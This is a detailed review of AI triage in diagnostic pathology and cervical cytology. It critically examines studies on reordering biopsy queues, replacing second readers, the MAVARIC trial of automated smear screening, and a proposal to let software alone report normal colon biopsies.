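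About 4% of the software's "normal" labels were wrong, but a pathologist read those slides anyway, after roughly the usual wait.

### Cancers in the routine queue

Laboratories already prioritise cases without AI, using the endoscopist's findings and the request form. Software therefore helps most with cancers that nobody suspected. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) looked for such cancers among 848 consecutive stomach biopsy cases in Wales. Clinicians had marked 487 as urgent and 361 as routine. The urgent group contained 34 cancers and the routine group 6 (counting high-grade dysplasia). Ibex's stomach software flagged all 40 and raised 23 false cancer alerts.

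Pathologists had already reported the cases when the software analysed them, so Aslam and colleagues could only simulate the new order. They point out that the software could have flagged the 6 cancers on the first day in the queue, whereas routine cases had a median turnaround of up to 26 working days. But that turnaround starts when the endoscopist takes the biopsy, so it includes preparing and scanning the slides. Even urgent cases had a median turnaround of 9 to 15 working days. If pathologists had reported the flagged cases only as fast as other urgent ones, the reports would have come 5, 9 or 12.5 working days sooner, depending on the health board.

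In one routine case, a pathologist diagnosed a cancer as a benign ulcer, and staff caught the error only because the software's result differed. Moving the case up the queue without showing the software's output could have produced the same wrong diagnosis sooner.

The software also flagged 45 routine cases with other findings, mostly intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. These patients may need monitoring, but few need an answer within days. With the 6 cancers and 15 false alerts, about 66 of the 361 routine cases (18%) would have moved forward in the queue. A laboratory that prioritised only suspected cancers would report those cases faster.

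The reported sensitivity is 100%, but the true figure could be as low as 91%, and the calculation does not count cancers that both the software and the pathologist missed. At least five of the 13 people who wrote the paper work for Ibex.

### A simulated hospital

*A Deep Learning Framework for Automated Triage of Breast Cancer Biopsies* (Susilo, Yuliana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a simulation can depend on its assumptions. The study involved no patients, and the version in the journal *Clinical Breast Cancer* is called a simulation study, although the preprint's title called it "a pragmatic trial". The slides were 10,000 computer-generated images of breast tissue, and the researchers trained and tested their software on images like these.

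They then simulated a Malaysian public hospital for 250 working days. Zuraw says in *AI-Driven Triage for Enhanced Breast Cancer Diagnostic Workflows*, a podcast episode about the paper, that the hospital had two pathologists, three technicians, one scanner and 5,000 cases. With AI setting the order, average turnaround fell from 7.24 to 4.47 days for suspicious cases and rose from 6.53 to 7.15 days for benign cases.

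Susilo and colleagues' baseline was a laboratory that reads cases in order of arrival. When they simulated a laboratory that moved cases forward if the patient's notes indicated high risk, turnaround for suspicious cases fell by 12% without AI, to about 6.4 days. In a laboratory that already sorts cases this way, the software would therefore shorten turnaround by about 1.9 days instead of 2.8.

Pathologists' workload also fell by 22.5% in the simulation. This was because they spent less time on cases that the software labelled benign; reordering a queue doesn't reduce workload, as the 100-case example shows. At a sensitivity of 96.5%, the software would label 3.5% of suspicious cases benign. If 20–30% of the 5,000 biopsies were suspicious, 35 to 53 patients a year would have an abnormal biopsy read later and more quickly. The predicted time saving depends on this less careful reading, but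 the simulation could not show how many diagnoses pathologists would miss as a result.

The simulation also leaves out computer failures, and the artificial slides may lack the variation in staining and scanning found in a real laboratory. Researchers can make simulations more realistic by measuring a real department first. For *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, researchers in Hamburg timed 1,408 examinations, labelled 600 X-rays to find out how common each abnormality was, and built these figures into their model. Even so, a simulation only shows radiologists becoming careless or distrustful if someone programs that behaviour into it.

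### Sending difficult cases to an expert

Triage can also determine who reads a case. In *Artificial intelligence-based triaging of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Lucassen, Stathonikos and colleagues (2024) trained software on moles, melanomas and growths in between. They used 27,167 specimens from Utrecht, 86.6% of which contained only common moles. They classed these as low complexity and everything else as high complexity, whether or not it was malignant, because harmless and dangerous growths can look alike and often need the same extra tests.

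In a simulated department, one skin specialist and four general pathologists together read 500 cases. With random allocation, each pathologist gets 13 complex cases per 100. When the software sends the 100 highest-scoring cases to the specialist, the specialist gets about 57 complex cases and each generalist gets 2.

Lucassen and colleagues assume that generalists recognise every complex case and refer it to the specialist, so each one is read twice. On that assumption, the software would prevent about 44 duplicate readings, reducing the department's total by 8%, from 552 to about 508. The benefit would be smaller in a hospital that already sends cases from its skin clinic to the specialist.

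The assumption matters for the 8 complex cases that still reach generalists. Readers tend to miss more disease when they rarely see it, and each generalist would now see 2 complex cases per 100 instead of 13. The 8 are also the complex cases that the software scored as most ordinary. But with random allocation, generalists would be the first to read 52 complex cases. The total number overlooked would increase only if generalists became more than six times as likely to overlook each one, so this routing probably makes patients safer overall.

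At a threshold that caught 99% of complex cases, the software missed seven, none of which pathologists had diagnosed as definite melanoma. But every test case contained a mole or a related growth, whereas a real laboratory receives every kind of skin biopsy. Lucassen and colleagues say that a laboratory would need either a second program to pick out specimens with these growths or software trained on other skin diseases too.

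AI can also change which tests are run. *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors* simulates this for an uncommon group of mole-like growths. The Utrecht laboratory normally tries antibody stains first and runs genetic tests if the stains are negative. In the simulation, if the software predicts that the stains would be negative, the laboratory skips them and goes straight to genetic tests. A wrong prediction should mainly waste money and time, because the genetic tests could still find the abnormality.

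In *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides*, Sinha, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used three models at the Mayo Clinic to rank the slides within each patient's case. The study covered 35 ovarian cancer patients with about 30 slides each. The first slide with a marked tumour was usually near the top, but a pathologist would have had to open the top six to nine slides, depending on the model, to find one in every patient. Such a ranking can help a pathologist choose which slides to read first, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

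### Skipping the second pathologist

Some systems described as triage remove a reader. Hunter and colleagues use the term for the Barrett's sponge test, although software could fully automate review for five of its eight categories. Other systems keep one pathologist and remove the second.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the first pathologist could sign the report without a second pathologist's review if their software identifies lung cancer in a biopsy or frozen section with high confidence. They calculated the effect using data from consecutive patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, without changing anyone's care.

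The software could have made a second review unnecessary for 172 of 250 biopsies (68.8%), all of which were cancers. It could have done the same for 225 of 271 frozen sections (83%), about two of which were benign. Guo and colleagues estimate that the hospital could avoid 1,350 second reviews of frozen sections a year. At the same error rate, the software would have called a benign lesion cancer in about 12 of those cases. If the first pathologist made the same mistake, the surgeon might remove more lung than necessary.

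The true error rates may be higher than these. Guo and colleagues decided in advance that at least 99% of the confident cancer labels had to be right, but they chose the thresholds using the same patients they tested, so the results were bound to meet that standard. Even if we take the results at face value, finding no errors in 172 biopsies is compatible with a true error rate of 1.7%.

In a further experiment, eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without the software, which raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. The software was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings made with AI, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. The pathologist was right without the software in only 12 of those 93, so automation bias explains few of the shared errors.

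A second pathologist would be especially useful in such cases, because agreement between the first pathologist and the software offers no protection. The 120 errors included all levels of confidence and several kinds of diagnosis, so shared errors may be rarer among confident cancers. To find out, the hospital could keep the second review for a year and count how often it corrects a cancer diagnosis that the first pathologist and the software both made.

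Breast screening programmes have more experience than pathology labs in using AI to replace a reader. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and further review settles disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved the number of human readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38% more cases needed further review, which took up some of the time saved.

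In the paper's own experiment, AI gave the first opinion and a radiologist gave the second. The odds of a radiologist correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as from a colleague. So readers don't always defer to software, and may defer more to each other. Final accuracy was still lower with AI first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms.

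### Does a low priority make readers less careful?

The order of a list can reveal how the software rated each case, but no study appears to have measured whether pathologists read the cases at the end less carefully.

The closest evidence from clinical use comes from brain scans. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) found two studies in which software moved scans with suspected bleeds up the queue. In one, the radiologists did not know about the reordering, and the median time to report flagged routine scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. In the other, they could see which scans the software had flagged, and the average for outpatients fell from 674 minutes to 70. Prioritisation can therefore speed up reporting without showing radiologists which scans were flagged.

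The software missed 26 of 86 bleeds in the first study and 205 of 1,760 in the second. Neither study examined how long those patients waited or whether the delay harmed them, so the main risk of prioritisation is still unmeasured, even in hospitals that have used it.

Hiding the labels does not remove the effect of rarity. Suppose 1,000 cases include 100 cancers, and the software is as accurate as the typical program in Thompson and colleagues' model. It flags 194 cases, about half of them cancers. The other 806 contain 5 cancers, or 0.6%.

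If rarity affected pathologists as much as it affected the volunteers described earlier, they would miss about 16 of the 100 cancers in an unsorted list. In a sorted list, they would miss 7% of the 95 flagged cancers (about 7) and 30% of the other 5 (1 or 2). Sorting would roughly halve the number of missed cancers. But if the software missed a patient's cancer, the pathologist would be about twice as likely to miss it too as in an unsorted list, and that patient would also have waited longest. Pathologists may be less affected by rarity than the volunteers were, and they would probably raise more false alarms among the flagged cases.

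A laboratory could reduce this risk by mixing some unflagged cases into the early part of the list, though this would delay the flagged ones slightly. It could also choose when pathologists read the unflagged cases. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that starting the day with the complex cases could prevent errors caused by fatigue. But that would leave the cases classified as simple, including any melanoma the software had misclassified, for the hours when pathologists are most tired.

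## Cervical smear screening and the machines that filed slides unread

A low-priority biopsy waits longer, but a pathologist still reads it. In 1998, US regulators let laboratories file the least suspicious cervical smears without anyone looking at them. A large British trial later measured how much disease this would have missed.

### Why smears came first

For a smear test, a nurse or doctor collects loose cells from the cervix. Laboratories used to receive these cells smeared straight onto glass, where blood and mucus could hide them. In the newer liquid-based method, the cells go into a fluid, and a machine deposits them on the slide in a thin, even layer. Technical staff called cytoscreeners then search the slide for abnormal cells.

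Screeners look for signs of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN), a change in the lining of the cervix that can turn into cancer. Pathologists grade it from 1 to 3, and doctors treat grade 2 or worse (CIN2+). A woman with a worrying smear goes for colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and can take a biopsy.

Cervical smear screening suits automation because there are so many slides and so few are abnormal. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports that England screened 3.6 million women aged 25 to 64 in 2008–9, and about 6.7% had an abnormal result. The work is also tiring. English guidelines limited screeners to five hours at the microscope a day, with a break at least every two hours. The experiments in Boston and South Wales also found that cytologists are more likely to miss abnormal cells when such cells are rare.

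### Ranking slides or choosing fields

AutoPap, made by the US company NeoPath, scanned each slide and ranked it by how likely it was to contain abnormal cells. The laboratory could file the lowest-ranked slides, labeled "No Further Review", as negative without anyone reading them. After a merger and a change of owner, AutoPap became Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint.

The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out 22 small areas, or fields of view, on each slide and moves the microscope to each in turn. If the screener sees nothing suspicious in those fields, the screener calls the slide negative. Otherwise the screener searches the whole slide. The system doesn't rank slides, so it can't clear any unread. Later versions of FocalPoint filed some slides unread and guided screeners to ten fields on each of the others.

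When a machine selects the fields to review, a screener looks at every slide but sees only a small part of most of them. A cancer can go unreported because the machine never showed the screener the abnormal cells or because the screener saw them and did not flag them.

### What US regulators allowed

The FDA first approved AutoPap in September 1995 for a second check of smears, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief* (1996). NeoPath then applied to use it for the first reading. An FDA advisory panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

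The FDA gave its approval on 5 May 1998. The approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, contains these limits:

- AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it processed successfully as needing no further review.
- It also had to pick out at least 15% for a second manual review.
- Laboratories were not to use it on slides they had designated "high risk".
- It was for conventional smears only.

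The FDA later extended the approval to one kind of liquid-based slide with the same 25% and 15% shares, according to PubAnnotation. The approval excluded high-risk slides, so the laboratory had to decide which women were at high risk.

NeoPath's evidence came from more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports fewer false negatives and false positives than then-current practice, but gives no figures for either.

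### The MAVARIC trial

By the mid-2000s, several studies had found that automated systems detected more abnormal smears than people did. But many compared different slides, different years or different ways of preparing the cells, and many did not check the results against biopsies. The British government's health research programme therefore paid for a randomised trial, MAVARIC, at one large laboratory in Manchester.

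Kitchener and colleagues collected samples from 73,266 women between March 2006 and February 2009 and included 72,837 of them. They randomly assigned general practices to one of two liquid-based methods, each with its own machine (FocalPoint or the ThinPrep Imaging System). They then randomly assigned each slide either to manual reading alone (24,566 slides) or to both manual and machine-assisted reading (48,271 slides). Screeners reading a slide by hand didn't know whether it would also have a machine-assisted reading.

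If the two readings of a slide disagreed, doctors acted on the more serious one. Women with clearly abnormal cells went for colposcopy. Those with slight abnormalities were tested for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes virtually all cervical cancers, and went for colposcopy if the test was positive. A biopsy could then show which reading had been right.

| Women with CIN2+ | Number |
|---|---|
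| Both readings led to referral | 577 |
| Only the manual reading did | 83 |
| Only the machine-assisted reading did | 31 |

Manual reading found 660 cases of CIN2 or worse (CIN2+) and machine-assisted reading found 608, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For CIN3 or worse it was 0.95. If manual reading finds 79% of all CIN2+, as estimated in earlier research, machine-assisted reading would find about 73%. Kitchener and colleagues had decided beforehand that a loss of 5 percentage points or more would be too much.

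Machine-assisted reading had slightly higher specificity than manual reading (97.3% against 96.8%). Manual reading led to about 250 more colposcopies, which found 47 more cases of CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues considered the extra colposcopies worthwhile.

They then reviewed 61 of the cases that only manual reading had caught. In 46, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the screener, who had missed or misjudged them. In the other 15, the reviewers found nothing abnormal in the selected fields, or the machine had filed the slide unread. Some of the missed cells lay at the edge of a field. A screener working by hand overlaps one field with the next, so those cells would have come into the centre of the view. Others were in fields with few cells, or in dark, crowded clumps.

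Boredom may have contributed too. All five screeners who used the machines found the work more monotonous than manual reading, and four preferred manual reading. The misses did not become less frequent over the three years, so inexperience is unlikely to explain them.

A Scottish study reached a more favourable conclusion. It randomly allocated about 110,000 samples to manual reading or the ThinPrep Imaging System and found high-grade abnormalities in similar shares of each group (1.38% by hand and 1.45% with the machine). But the researchers counted abnormal smears, not confirmed disease, and nobody read the same slide both ways. MAVARIC is the better test of whether the machines miss disease, although all its slides came from one laboratory.

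### Faster reading, similar cost

A first reading took about 5.3 minutes by hand and 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with a machine. However, screeners got through only 60–80% more slides a day, because the machines did not speed up second checks and their other duties. A laboratory handling 80,000 slides a year would need six screeners instead of eight or nine.

The machines cost about as much as they saved. Kitchener and colleagues put the cost of each CIN2+ detected at £2,892 with machines and £2,838 without. This comparison assumes that the machines run at full capacity, but many English laboratories were too small to keep them fully used. The researchers recommended against introducing machine-assisted reading.

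### How safe were the unread slides?

The results for No Further Review were much better. Kitchener and colleagues retrieved FocalPoint's rankings for 20,882 slides, of which the system had marked 4,569 (21.9%) for no further review. Ten of the 321 women with CIN2+ (3.1%) had slides in that group. Four of the ten had CIN3 or worse, including one with a very early invasive cancer.

In the trial, staff gave these slides a rapid review of about 90 seconds. The review caught none of the four most serious cases, so it added little protection.

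Most of the misses were in samples that did not come from routine screening, such as those from colposcopy clinics.

| | Routine samples | Other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Slides ranked | 17,231 | 3,651 |
| Marked for no further review | 3,740 | 829 |
| Women with CIN2+ | 222 | 99 |
| CIN2+ among the slides marked | 2 (0.9%) | 8 (8.1%) |
| Marked slides with CIN2+ | 1 in 1,870 | 1 in 104 |

CIN2+ was about twice as common in the non-routine samples as in the routine ones, but FocalPoint missed nine times as large a share of it. Although the numbers are small, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports the FDA's decision to keep high-risk slides from being filed unread.

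With only two misses, the true share among routine samples could be as high as about 3%. It could also be higher because Kitchener and colleagues only learned of disease that one of the readings had detected. If a screener and FocalPoint both passed a slide, nobody investigated further.

Follow-up studies are more reassuring on that point. Kitchener and colleagues summarise an Italian study by Troni and colleagues of 33,646 women with negative smears, some screened by AutoPap and the rest read by people in the usual way. Among the 30,658 women who returned for their next test, the rate of CIN2+ did not differ significantly between the groups. In another Italian study, by Bulgaresi and colleagues, staff quickly reviewed 24,503 slides that AutoPap had cleared. Only 31 looked suspicious enough to matter, but about half of the women asked to return for a repeat smear never came.

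FocalPoint also divided the slides it did not clear into five equal groups by risk, so we can work out what would have happened if the laboratory had left more slides unread.

| Routine slides left unread | Share of slides | CIN2+ left unread |
|---|---|---|
| No Further Review only | 22% | 2 of 222 (0.9%) |
| Also the lowest-risk fifth of the rest | 39% | 11 of 222 (5.0%) |
| Also the next fifth | 55% | 23 of 222 (10.4%) |

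Increasing the number of unread slides by a factor of less than two would have increased the amount of missed disease by a factor of more than five. The 25% limit was therefore close to the largest share of slides that this machine could safely leave unread.

No Further Review did better than guided reading on cost. When FocalPoint only cleared slides and people read the rest by hand, the cost per slide fell from £5.29 to £5.01. A health service willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case of CIN2+ found would still do better to have people read every slide. That figure includes the non-routine samples, where most of the misses were, so it probably undervalues No Further Review for routine screening. Kitchener and colleagues thought No Further Review deserved more study.

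They also foresaw a rival approach, in which every sample is tested for HPV and screeners read only the positive ones. England now uses this system. Most samples still go unread, but laboratories select them using a separate test for the virus rather than a machine's analysis of the cells a screener would read.

### Deep learning and the cell gallery

Hologic's FDA-authorised Genius, one of the newer deep-learning systems, selects fields for a screener to review instead of clearing slides itself. It scans a slide holding 5,000 to 100,000 cells and displays a gallery of 30 images of the most relevant cells or clusters, with another 30 available on request. The screener must look through the whole gallery for every case and can move around the full scan. If doubt remains, someone examines the glass slide.

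The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a test on 1,994 slides at four US laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of a cytologist and a pathologist read all the site's slides by hand, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, then with Genius, with at least two weeks between readings. An expert panel examined the slides to decide the correct diagnoses. The figures below are for cancers and high-grade lesions, which are roughly equivalent to CIN2 and CIN3.

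| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reading | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| ThinPrep Imaging System | 77.9% | 96.6% |
| Genius | 81.5% | 94.8% |

Much of this gain came from grading. Calling a high-grade slide low-grade counted as a miss, even though the woman would still have had some follow-up. Calling it normal is worse, and teams did so in 23 of 762 readings of high-grade slides by hand and in 23 with Genius. They called cancer slides normal in 1 of 96 readings by hand and 4 of 96 with Genius, a difference that could be due to chance.

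Teams also raised more false alarms with Genius, classing 3.3% of normal slides as low-grade lesion or worse, compared with 1.8% by hand. In a national programme, this could mean thousands of extra referrals.

The benefit also varied between laboratories. With Genius, sensitivity for high-grade lesions rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one site but fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another. Genius seems to have made readers' performance more similar, which helps laboratories with low sensitivity but may harm those that already perform well.

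This test can't overturn MAVARIC's finding that machine-assisted reading detected less disease than manual reading. The reference diagnoses came from experts reviewing the same slides, without biopsies. The teams always read the slides manually first, so they may have remembered some of them when they used Genius. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, which probably kept readers more alert than routine screening would.

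Routine use of such systems depends on scanning, which cytology has been slow to adopt. Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane (2026) cite a 2023 American Society of Cytopathology survey in which most of the 327 respondents did not routinely scan cytology slides. Respondents worried about image quality and cost, although pathologists were interested in AI-assisted screening. Training data are also scarcer. CytoFM, the first foundation model for cytology, was trained on 1.4 million image patches, compared with 1.3 billion for Prov-GigaPath, a model for tissue slides.

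### Second checks and workload limits

AutoPap's approval required a second manual review of at least 15% of slides. Because the machine chose these slides for their risk, the review should catch more errors than a random sample of the same size, but it can't give an unbiased miss rate. A "second" review also implies that a person has already read the slide, so it doesn't cover the quarter of slides that nobody reads. To measure errors there, a laboratory would need a random audit with a large sample, because misses are rare.

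English laboratories instead gave every negative slide a rapid review. The Manchester results show that a quick second look can miss the same disease.

US law also limits how many slides a person can screen. A federal law of 1988 introduced a maximum of 100 slides in no less than eight hours. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exposé of laboratories whose errors caused cervical cancers to be missed. The professional group CETC (2012) cites the exposé in its comments on workload.

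That limit assumed that people would search the whole slide. When machines began to select fields, laboratories counted the slides inconsistently, according to FDA (2016). In July 2010 the agency clarified the rule. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if it gets a full manual review, and as one and a half if it needs both. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that many laboratories were relieved to have a clear answer.

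The FDA applies the same half-slide rule to Genius, so a screener could read 200 cases in eight hours, or one every 2.4 minutes. The cytologists in the Genius study had median times of 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster ones were no less accurate. But only 12 cytologists took part, and they fitted the study around other work, so their results can't show how well someone reads near the end of a 200-case day.

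In Manchester, screeners using the machines read 66 to 75 slides a day, far below the US maximum. CETC wanted regulators to reconsider the limits by measuring how workload affects sensitivity. A laboratory that used AI to remove easy biopsies would face a similar question, because its pathologists would read fewer slides but a larger share would be difficult.

### The next smear

A woman whose lesion is missed usually has another chance to have it found at her next screening. At the time of MAVARIC, England invited women for screening every three years up to age 49 and every five years from 50 to 64. Each test uses a fresh sample of cells, so a lesion that shed few abnormal cells the first time may be visible the next.

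Machine-assisted reading found 8% less CIN2+ in a single round. Over the lifetimes of 10,000 women, however, Kitchener and colleagues' model predicted only about 4% more cancers (72 instead of 69) and one more death (13 instead of 12), because later tests would find much of what the first one missed.

This protection works only for women who return for later tests, and it doesn't help those whose cancer develops unusually fast. In 2008–9, about 79% of eligible women in England were up to date with their tests.

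### How far the precedent reaches

The record of No Further Review is good evidence that a laboratory can leave some slides unread without missing much disease, but that record depended heavily on how rare the disease was. Only 1.3% of the ranked routine smears came from women with CIN2+, whereas 42% of the Coventry bowel slides were abnormal.

If software sorted the bowel slides exactly as well as FocalPoint sorted routine smears, clearing 0.9% of diseased slides and 22% of the rest, a cleared slide's odds of disease would fall 24-fold in either setting. That leaves disease in 1 of every 1,870 cleared smears, but it would leave disease in about 1 of every 35 cleared bowel slides.

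IGUANA does better than this on archived slides. At 99% sensitivity it cuts the odds that a cleared slide is abnormal 54-fold, and that figure counts any abnormality, whereas FocalPoint's figures count only CIN2+. FocalPoint cleared 99 of the 1,505 smears with any abnormal result, or 6.6%. Cervical screening can tolerate those misses because most slight abnormalities don't come from disease that needs treatment. Newer software may therefore be more accurate than FocalPoint, which set the precedent, and still leave more disease unread, because disease is much more common in biopsies than in smears.

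Doctors take most biopsies because of symptoms or because they have seen something abnormal. This makes biopsies more like the non-routine smears in Manchester than the routine ones, and FocalPoint missed 8% of the disease in the non-routine smears. If the FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides were applied to biopsies, it could rule out a large share of them.

Smears and biopsies also have different roles. A smear identifies women who need further investigation, and MAVARIC used biopsies to determine which smear results were wrong. A biopsy usually provides the final diagnosis. If it is wrongly reported as normal, the clinician may stop investigating, and no screening programme will invite the patient back in three years.

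The sponge test for Barrett's oesophagus is a closer match to cervical screening, since a doctor can follow up a positive result with an endoscopy. Among ordinary biopsies, the closest parallel is those from patients under regular surveillance, who will have more tissue taken whatever the result. The precedent gives much less support for leaving a slide unread when it comes from a single biopsy taken to explain a new symptom.

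## The proposal to let AI report normal biopsies alone, and the rules it meets

US regulators let AutoPap file smears without human review, but they capped the share of slides it could file this way and excluded high-risk women. Jia and colleagues would also set conditions for AI-only biopsy reports, but they would check those conditions for each case. They call this autonomous decision support.

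### Three routes

Each case would take one of three routes. On the AI-only route, the software's result is final and nobody reviews it. On the clinician-only route, the software makes no prediction. On the shared route, the clinician sees the prediction and the reasons for it, then decides.

Other researchers had already proposed parts of this. In CoDoC, a scheme by Dvijotham and colleagues, AI decides alone when it is confident; otherwise a clinician decides alone. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions are too serious to leave to AI, however confident it is. Smith and colleagues proposed AI-only reports for chest X-rays that software confidently labels normal, with radiologists reading the rest as usual. Jia and colleagues think this wastes the software's ability to point out abnormalities a person might miss.

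The closest scheme, by Leibig and colleagues, is for breast screening. Software reports the mammograms it rates normal with high confidence. If a radiologist reads a mammogram as normal but the software rates it abnormal with high confidence, the software warns the radiologist. In tests on past mammograms, sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for unaided radiologists.

These schemes route cases mainly by the software's prediction and confidence. Jia and colleagues would also consider the type of task, the patient's clinical details, the harm a wrong answer could do, and the known weaknesses of the software and the clinicians. Developers and clinicians would together turn these factors into rules for each tool and review the rules whenever the software changed.

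### One colon biopsy

Jia and colleagues use COBIx to show how the rules could work. Suppose a 50-year-old woman has watery diarrhoea. The endoscopist sees nothing wrong but takes a biopsy, and the laboratory stains it with H&E and scans it.

COBIx first checks the image. The slide goes to a pathologist if it is blurred or folded, has too little tissue for a diagnosis, or includes tissue from the small bowel or anus. The FDA has begun to clear AI for quality checks like this. In August 2026, Leica Biosystems (2026) announced a clearance for AI-assisted quality control software, which it called an industry first.

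If the woman's slide passes, COBIx measures the tissue much as IGUANA does, then labels the slide normal or assigns it to one of four abnormal categories. Even a small area of cancer or high-grade dysplasia makes the whole slide abnormal, so a pathologist has to read it. This precaution is sensible because the abnormalities IGUANA missed were often small. But all 13 adenomas it missed had only low-grade dysplasia, so a rule limited to high-risk features might not have caught them.

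COBIx also gives a confidence score. Low-confidence slides go to a pathologist, as do those it confidently classifies as abnormal. It confidently classifies the woman's slide as normal, so the laboratory next considers her history.

If she had received a transplant, a pathologist would read the slide, because donated immune cells can attack the recipient's bowel. This condition, called graft-versus-host disease, is too rare for COBIx to have learned to recognise. A doctor who suspects it can also send the slide to a pathologist.

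The last check is whether the endoscopist saw an abnormality. If so, a "normal" label would be suspicious, and a pathologist would have to read the slide. This woman's bowel looked normal and she has had no transplant, so the laboratory could send an AI-only report.

The endoscopy rule would probably catch many errors. Of the 218 missed slides that Evans and colleagues reviewed, 44 showed definite polyps, and endoscopists usually sample a polyp because they have seen it. But the rule would not protect this woman if her diarrhoea came from microscopic colitis, which is seldom visible at endoscopy. Many biopsies from normal-looking bowels are probably taken for diarrhoea, so sending all diarrhoea biopsies to a pathologist would leave few for the AI to report alone.

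Even without that exception, AI could report only a small share of a laboratory's requests alone. Normal large bowel biopsies are 3–4% of requests. If COBIx could clear 54% of them, as IGUANA did at 99% sensitivity, AI-only reports would cover about 2%, and the endoscopy rule would reduce that further.

The rules also depend on the request form. If a doctor forgets to mention a transplant, the laboratory could treat the patient as though they had never had one. A safer design would send any case with missing information to a pathologist, though pathologists would then have more cases to read.

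### Why remove the human check?

Jia and colleagues argue that checking every AI result adds to overworked clinicians' workload. With AI-only reports for some cases, clinicians would check only the rest and could spend more time on difficult ones. Patients could also get results sooner. However, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the cases removed would be the quickest to read.

They also doubt that the human check works. Besides the evidence on automation bias, they cite a mammography study in which computer-aided detection may have reduced sensitivity. That study involved an older kind of software and a different task. In the reader experiments described earlier, AI helped pathologists find prostate cancer, but false labels badly misled radiologists. Human checking can therefore work well or badly, and its failures do not show that AI alone would be safer.

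Having pathologists check the slides that software labels normal has some value even if they miss some of its errors. Suppose the software labels 1,000 slides normal and 10 are actually abnormal. If pathologists recognise only half of those 10 after seeing the label, reading all 1,000 would still find disease in 5 patients. Whether that is worth the reading time depends on which diseases the 5 patients have and what else the pathologists could do with the time.

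Jia and colleagues' third argument is that a clinician who accepts a wrong prediction may take the blame, even if the software gave no usable explanation of how it reached the prediction. They call such a clinician a "liability sink". They accept that clinicians should answer for their decisions, and object only to blaming them for output they could not evaluate.

A pathologist who looks at a slide can check a label of "normal" against the tissue without understanding the software. The argument is stronger when the tissue doesn't visibly support the prediction, such as a prognosis calculated from patterns that no pathologist recognises, or when a laboratory allows so little time per slide that the check is a formality.

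Some of the people behind the proposal have a stake in its success. David Snead and Simon Graham are co-founders and shareholders of Histofy, a pathology AI company, and Harriet Evans has worked sessions for the company. The funders include a foundation linked to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims. These interests are a reason to want evidence from other groups, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

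### What a confidence score can promise

Jia and colleagues describe a score of 0.9 as high confidence. Even if the score is accurate, 1 in 10 slides scored 0.9 for "normal" would be abnormal, far too many to leave unread. The threshold for an AI-only report would have to be much closer to 1.

Overconfidence is most harmful near the top of the scale. Suppose COBIx gives 1,000 slides a score of 0.99. If the score is accurate, 10 of them are abnormal, but if only 95% of such slides are normal, 50 are. The scores alone would not show which is the case.

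An accurate score can become misleading when the software is moved to another hospital. Suppose developers calibrate it on the Coventry archive, where 58% of slides are normal, and a laboratory uses it where only 34.5% are. The odds that a slide is normal before anyone examines it fall from about 1.38 to 0.53. If nothing else changes, a slide scored 0.99 has about a 97.4% chance of being normal, so about 1 in 39 such slides would be abnormal instead of 1 in 100.

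Jia and colleagues point out that experts have not agreed on the best way to calculate confidence. Networks tend to give higher scores to images they classify correctly than to those they misclassify or that differ from their training data. The scores therefore help to rank cases, but some errors still score high. For this reason, Jia and colleagues want the clinical checks as well, and want regulators to require proof that accuracy rises in step with confidence. A laboratory issuing AI-only reports would mostly need that proof for the highest scores, where errors are so rare that measuring them takes many slides.

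The clinical checks cover only problems someone has anticipated. Jia and colleagues suggest that a doctor who suspects spirochaetosis could direct the biopsy to a pathologist if COBIx proved poor at finding it. But the bacteria change the tissue so little that the doctor may have no reason to suspect them until a pathologist reports them. A pathologist reading the slide can also notice a mismatch with the patient's history that no rule covers.

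### Fewer normal slides to learn from

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could leave pathologists less skilled. Doctors learn to read images by starting with simple cases, so trainees could lack practice if software reported most of the normal ones. Experienced pathologists could also lose their sense of what normal tissue looks like and how common it is, and start to overdiagnose.

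The second effect resembles the change in readers' judgement when disease becomes more common, but it could last longer. Pathologists would still read some normal slides, but only those the software had flagged as suspicious. A trainee who saw only those slides would come to think that normal bowel often has slightly odd glands or a few extra immune cells.

COBIx alone would probably do little damage, because it would remove only perhaps a fifth of large bowel biopsies and about 2% of a laboratory's total requests from pathologists' work. The loss would be more serious if laboratories also adopted similar tools for the stomach, skin, prostate and breast.

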